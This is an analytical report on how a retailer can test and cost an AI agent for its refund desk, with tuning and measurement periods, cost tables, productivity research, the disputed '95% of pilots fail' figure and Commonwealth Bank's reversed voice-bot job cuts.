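Penda's experience shows how much tuning can matter. Clinicians used an early version of its tool, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background, then kept adjusting it during an induction period at the start of the study. Its testers had found, for example, that acknowledging one warning could trigger another, and that too many warnings led clinicians to ignore them all. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic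 errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The effect was stronger after the induction period, but Penda also began coaching staff around that time, so the adjustments alone can't be credited with the improvement. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which supplied the model.

The retailer can follow the same order, making any changes it likes during a tuning period and then keeping everything fixed during a measurement period. It needs to do this twice, because reviewing and handovers don't start until the agent is live.

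| Period | Length | What the retailer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning in shadow running | Up to 6 weeks | Model, instructions, tools, order record |
| Measurement in shadow running | 1 month | Nothing |
| Tuning with approval before action | 2 weeks | Review screen, handovers, division of work among staff |
| Measurement with approval before action | 9 weeks | Nothing, except urgent repairs |

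Requests from the tuning periods don't count towards the pass marks, but serious errors still pause the agent in every period. The tuning periods need an end date, or a team that keeps finding improvements will never reach the test. If live tuning reveals a fault in the agent's instructions, the team has to repeat the shadow measurement with the corrected version before it goes live, using old requests where possible.

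The freeze also has to cover the work around the agent. A new review screen, for example, can change how long reviewers take and how many errors they miss, even if the agent's decisions stay the same. During measurement, the team can write down ideas for the next version and try them on recorded requests.

Even when a process is frozen, people's performance changes as they get used to it. Research by He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and approached double only after nine months. Nine weeks at the refund desk may therefore understate what experienced reviewers could do. If the average review time falls from four minutes in the first week to three in the last, the retailer should check the planted errors before counting this as an improvement. If reviewers still catch 80% of them, they have become faster at the same work, but if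 they catch fewer, they are saving time by checking less.

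## Does the delegation pay once everything is counted?

Delegating pays if the organisation spends less on each request than before, including the cost of mistakes and of the people around the agent:

total cost per request = (staff + agent + review + rework + errors) ÷ all requests received

The average saving per request includes requests that the agent escalates, both in the total saving and in the number of requests it is divided by. At the refund desk with one decision in ten reviewed, a routine request costs £2.10: 50p for the agent, 20p for review and £1.40 for errors. The same request costs £5.63 when staff decide it, so the agent saves £3.53 on each routine request. But the retailer also pays for the agent to read 1,000 hard requests that staff then decide as before, which lowers the average saving across all 4,000 requests to £2.52 each. The formula leaves out serious errors because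 the retailer caps them instead of pricing them.

### What the usual measures leave out

The agent decides the routine requests, which make up 75% of the total but took only 58% of the staff's time. The average request costs £6 in staff time, so the agent saves about £3.50 in labour per request, averaged over all requests. A manager who multiplied £6 by 75% would expect £4.50 and overestimate the savings by £4,000 a month. Neither figure includes the cost of the agent. Another problem with relying on the share automated is that a team required to raise it can do so by letting the agent keep requests it should escalate.

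Time saved doesn't account for errors, and people estimate it badly. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Even when it is measured correctly, saved time is worth nothing to the retailer until somebody uses it for something else.

Customer satisfaction ratings can make an agent's work look better or worse than it was. Customers will probably rate the agent highly if it gives them a refund they weren't owed, but may not if it correctly refuses one. At Alibaba, customers gave poor ratings even to the chats that the agent finished quickly on its own.

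### The refund desk's full bill

The pilot's error rate on routine requests was 3.5%. The table assumes that staff catch half of those errors when they must approve every decision, and none when they review only a sample.

| Cost per request received | Staff only | Every decision approved first | One in ten reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, routine requests | £3.50 | – | – |
| Staff, hard requests | £2.50 | £2.50 | £2.50 |
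| Agent | – | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| Review | – | £1.50 | £0.15 |
| Errors, routine requests | £0.72 | £0.53 | £1.05 |
| Errors, hard requests | £0.88 | £0.88 | £0.88 |
| Total | £7.60 | £5.91 | £5.08 |

The table leaves out rework. About 52 times a month, a reviewer rejects a wrong decision and somebody has to decide the request again. Even if each new decision takes the full 9 minutes 20 seconds, this adds only 6p to the £5.91.

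Approving every decision costs £5,400 a month more than reviewing a tenth and stops about 52 errors, or £103 per error. If an error costs £40, full approval costs more than it saves. Even reviewers who caught every error would prevent only £4,200 of losses for £6,000. The argument for full approval therefore has to rest on serious errors and on the non-inferiority margin. Full approval reduces the share of routine customers affected by the agent's errors from 3.5%, which fails the non-inferiority test, to 1.75%, which is below the 2.4% for staff.

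Some costs are easy to forget because they come out of other budgets. The auditor's monthly sample and the planted errors add 8p a request. If the retailer keeps back one day's routine requests each week to train new employees, it gives up another 60p of the saving under sampled review, which brings the total to £5.76.

The pilot also costs money. If two judges each spend four minutes on each of the 6,300 decisions in the two arms, the marking alone costs £25,200, or two and a half months of savings at the sampled rate. That is acceptable once, but if the retailer had to repeat the whole test every six months because of a new model, marking would consume more than 40% of the savings. This is a good reason to replay old requests where possible.

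### Where the saving disappears

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the value at which the agent saves nothing.

| Assumption | Value used | No saving if every decision is approved first | No saving if one in ten is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate, routine requests | 3.5% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Cost of an ordinary error | £40 | Never | £345 |
| Time per review | 4 min | 8.5 min | 71 min |
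| Agent's price per request | £0.50 | £2.20 | £3.02 |
| Share of all requests the agent decides | 75% | 17% | 12% |
| Share of freed staff hours put to use | 100% | 15% | 25% |

"Never" appears because approval leaves fewer errors than the desk makes today, so a higher cost per error makes the agent look better. The saving under full approval depends most on review time. It falls below the required £1 once a review takes just under six minutes, and a reviewer who needs 8.5 minutes is almost deciding the request from scratch.

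The last row is the most likely to cause trouble. The agent frees 267 staff hours a month with full approval and 447 with sampling. The calculation values each of these hours at £30, but the retailer has promised that nobody will lose their job for a year. If all five employees stay at the desk with nothing else to do, the total cost per request is £7.91 with full approval and £8.43 with sampling, and the retailer would be better off without the agent. It has to say before the pilot whether the hours will go to a second shop, to other departments, or to posts it leaves empty when people resign.

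### Faster work and unchanged earnings

Software development provides the best measurements so far of how much faster work reaches the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before that tool spread.

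With all the tools together, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. The 30% excludes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly. Without them, recorded changes rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

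The gains shrink at each stage from writing code to releasing it. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this decline to the human work between stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. An elasticity this low means that more output can't easily replace human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions.

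A simple version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the output of the AI-assisted stage and H the human effort that follows, both starting at 1 and given equal weight for illustration:

final output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If A doubles and H stays the same, final output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by at most 26%.

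In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers found no sign that adopters were already following a different trend.

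The refund desk has a similar limit. Hard requests account for £3.38 (44%) of the current £7.60 cost, including the cost of errors staff make on them. Even an agent that was free, made no errors and needed no review would not reduce that £3.38.

Surveys show a similar gap for whole companies. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% thought it had contributed at all to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported 39% the year before, although fewer organisations were scaling AI then.

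Nobody checked these answers against company accounts. A respondent whose company doesn't measure the effect can hardly report one, and the small group with the largest reported gains was about twice as likely as the rest to have a defined way of measuring them. The question also covers the whole enterprise, and an agent that saves a refund desk £10,000 a month may be well worth having but have no visible effect on a large retailer's earnings. Tinkoff and colleagues found more change within single functions. About 38% of respondents whose organisations used AI in service operations reported lower costs there, mostly by 10% or less.

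Part of the explanation may be that freed time turns into more work. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees, in which AI raised people's productivity but did not reduce the work they had to do. The extra output can be valuable if the company can sell it, but a refund desk can't, because customers determine how many requests it gets.

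### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Anyone who proposes a pilot is likely to hear that 95% of pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and spread through a *Fortune* article (Estrada, 2025).

According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully implemented one. The other 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026) points out that one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

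The report's definition of success was also demanding and vague. It required users or executives to have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are Completely Wrong*, quotes the report's warning that six months of observation may be too short for complex systems. The report also says that large enterprises took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation, which means many of their pilots could not have succeeded in time.

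The sample was small, with interviews at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses collected at conferences. Estrada's article gave larger numbers. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, which is unclear from the report, about ten had run a pilot and three had succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate would then run from 7% to 65%. Wiblin read the figures correctly as one in four, but that rate comes from the same few companies and is no better as a forecast.

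The researchers also had a stake in the conclusion. They recommend agents that remember and learn, and name their own project, NANDA, as part of the infrastructure for such agents. Wiblin says all four researchers were developing or selling such technology and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

A failure rate of this kind would be hard to use even with a better sample, because it counts every tool that doesn't go into use as a failure, including tools the organisation was right to reject.

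### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of them would be cut because of a new AI voice bot on the customer enquiry line. The bot sorted incoming calls, and the bank said the bot had reduced call volume by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

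But the Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer telephones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, managers also admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

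Both sides may have been right about the calls, because the bot could have removed 2,000 a week while other causes added more than that. The bank would have needed a comparison group to separate the bot's effect from those other causes. For example, it could have sent a random share of callers straight to a person, as the refund desk does with its requests. No published account mentions such a comparison.

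Even if the figure is accurate, 2,000 calls don't obviously amount to 45 jobs. They come to about nine calls per employee per working day, which would fill the day only if each took about 50 minutes. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, so the saving could have been larger, but then the bank should have counted hours instead of calls.

The bank continued to cut jobs after the reversal. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, reports a later round of about 120 cuts, following one of about 300, though automation directly affected only six positions. Job cuts from AI have also fallen short of expectations elsewhere. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents whose organisations use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, compared with 32% who had expected this a year earlier.

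### Why the saving may shrink after the pilot

Demand, which the bank misjudged, is one of several factors that can change when an agent moves from a pilot to full use. The table starts from the £6,780 a month the refund agent saves when staff approve every decision, and changes one factor at a time.

| What changes | Example | Monthly saving | Can the pilot measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen cases | Only 60% of requests are routine | £5,020 | Yes, by shadow running on the wider group |
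| Expert attention | Reviewers catch a quarter of errors instead of half | £5,730 | Partly |
| Supplier's discount | The agent costs £1 a request | £4,780 | Usage yes, future price no |
| New demand | 10% more requests | £4,420 | No |
| Harder remaining work | Hard requests take 10% longer | £5,780 | Partly |

A pilot usually covers the work that suits the agent best. The retailer might next extend the agent to a furniture shop, where more requests involve damage and collection. Before promising the same saving there, the retailer can sort a few hundred of that shop's old requests into routine and hard ones.

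Pilots also get more attention than ordinary operations. The best employees review the decisions, the developers read the logs, and the supplier may send an engineer for free. If that engineer spends 35 hours a month on the agent and would cost £60 an hour, the retailer's calculation omits £2,100 a month, almost a third of the saving. Everyone who works on the pilot, including the supplier's staff, should therefore record their hours. The retailer can also use reviewers from the normal rota and have the project team step back for the last few weeks, though people who know about the trial may still take more care than they will a year later.

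A supplier may offer a low price at first to win the contract. The pilot can record how much computing each request uses, so the retailer can work out the cost at the supplier's list price, but it can't reveal next year's price. The bill may rise even if unit prices fall. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes in the survey report that the number of tokens, the pieces of text suppliers charge for, has grown faster than their price has dropped. One in five respondents said that running costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI.

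New demand is harder to detect, and it doesn't show up in the total cost per request. If refunds become quick and easy, more customers may ask for one. Each request still costs £5.91, but 400 more of them add about £2,360 a month, before counting the refunds themselves. The pilot can't measure this because the retailer draws lots only after a request has arrived, so both arms receive the same number. To measure it, the retailer would have to offer the faster service to a random group of customers in advance, tell them about it, and compare how many requests they and the other customers make over several months.

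Delegating simple requests to an agent is meant to leave staff with the harder ones. ITPro reports that Commonwealth Bank said it wanted its bot to handle simple requests so that staff could concentrate on those needing "empathy and experience". During the refund desk's pilot, staff still decide half of the routine requests, so the trial measures only part of the effect. The retailer can give two employees only hard requests for a month and compare their times and errors with their earlier record. If handovers lengthened hard requests as much as technical escalations lengthened chats at Alibaba, the saving would fall by £2,100.

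No single change in the table removes the saving. If all five happen, the retailer pays about £2,900 a month more than it would have paid staff to handle the original 4,000 requests.
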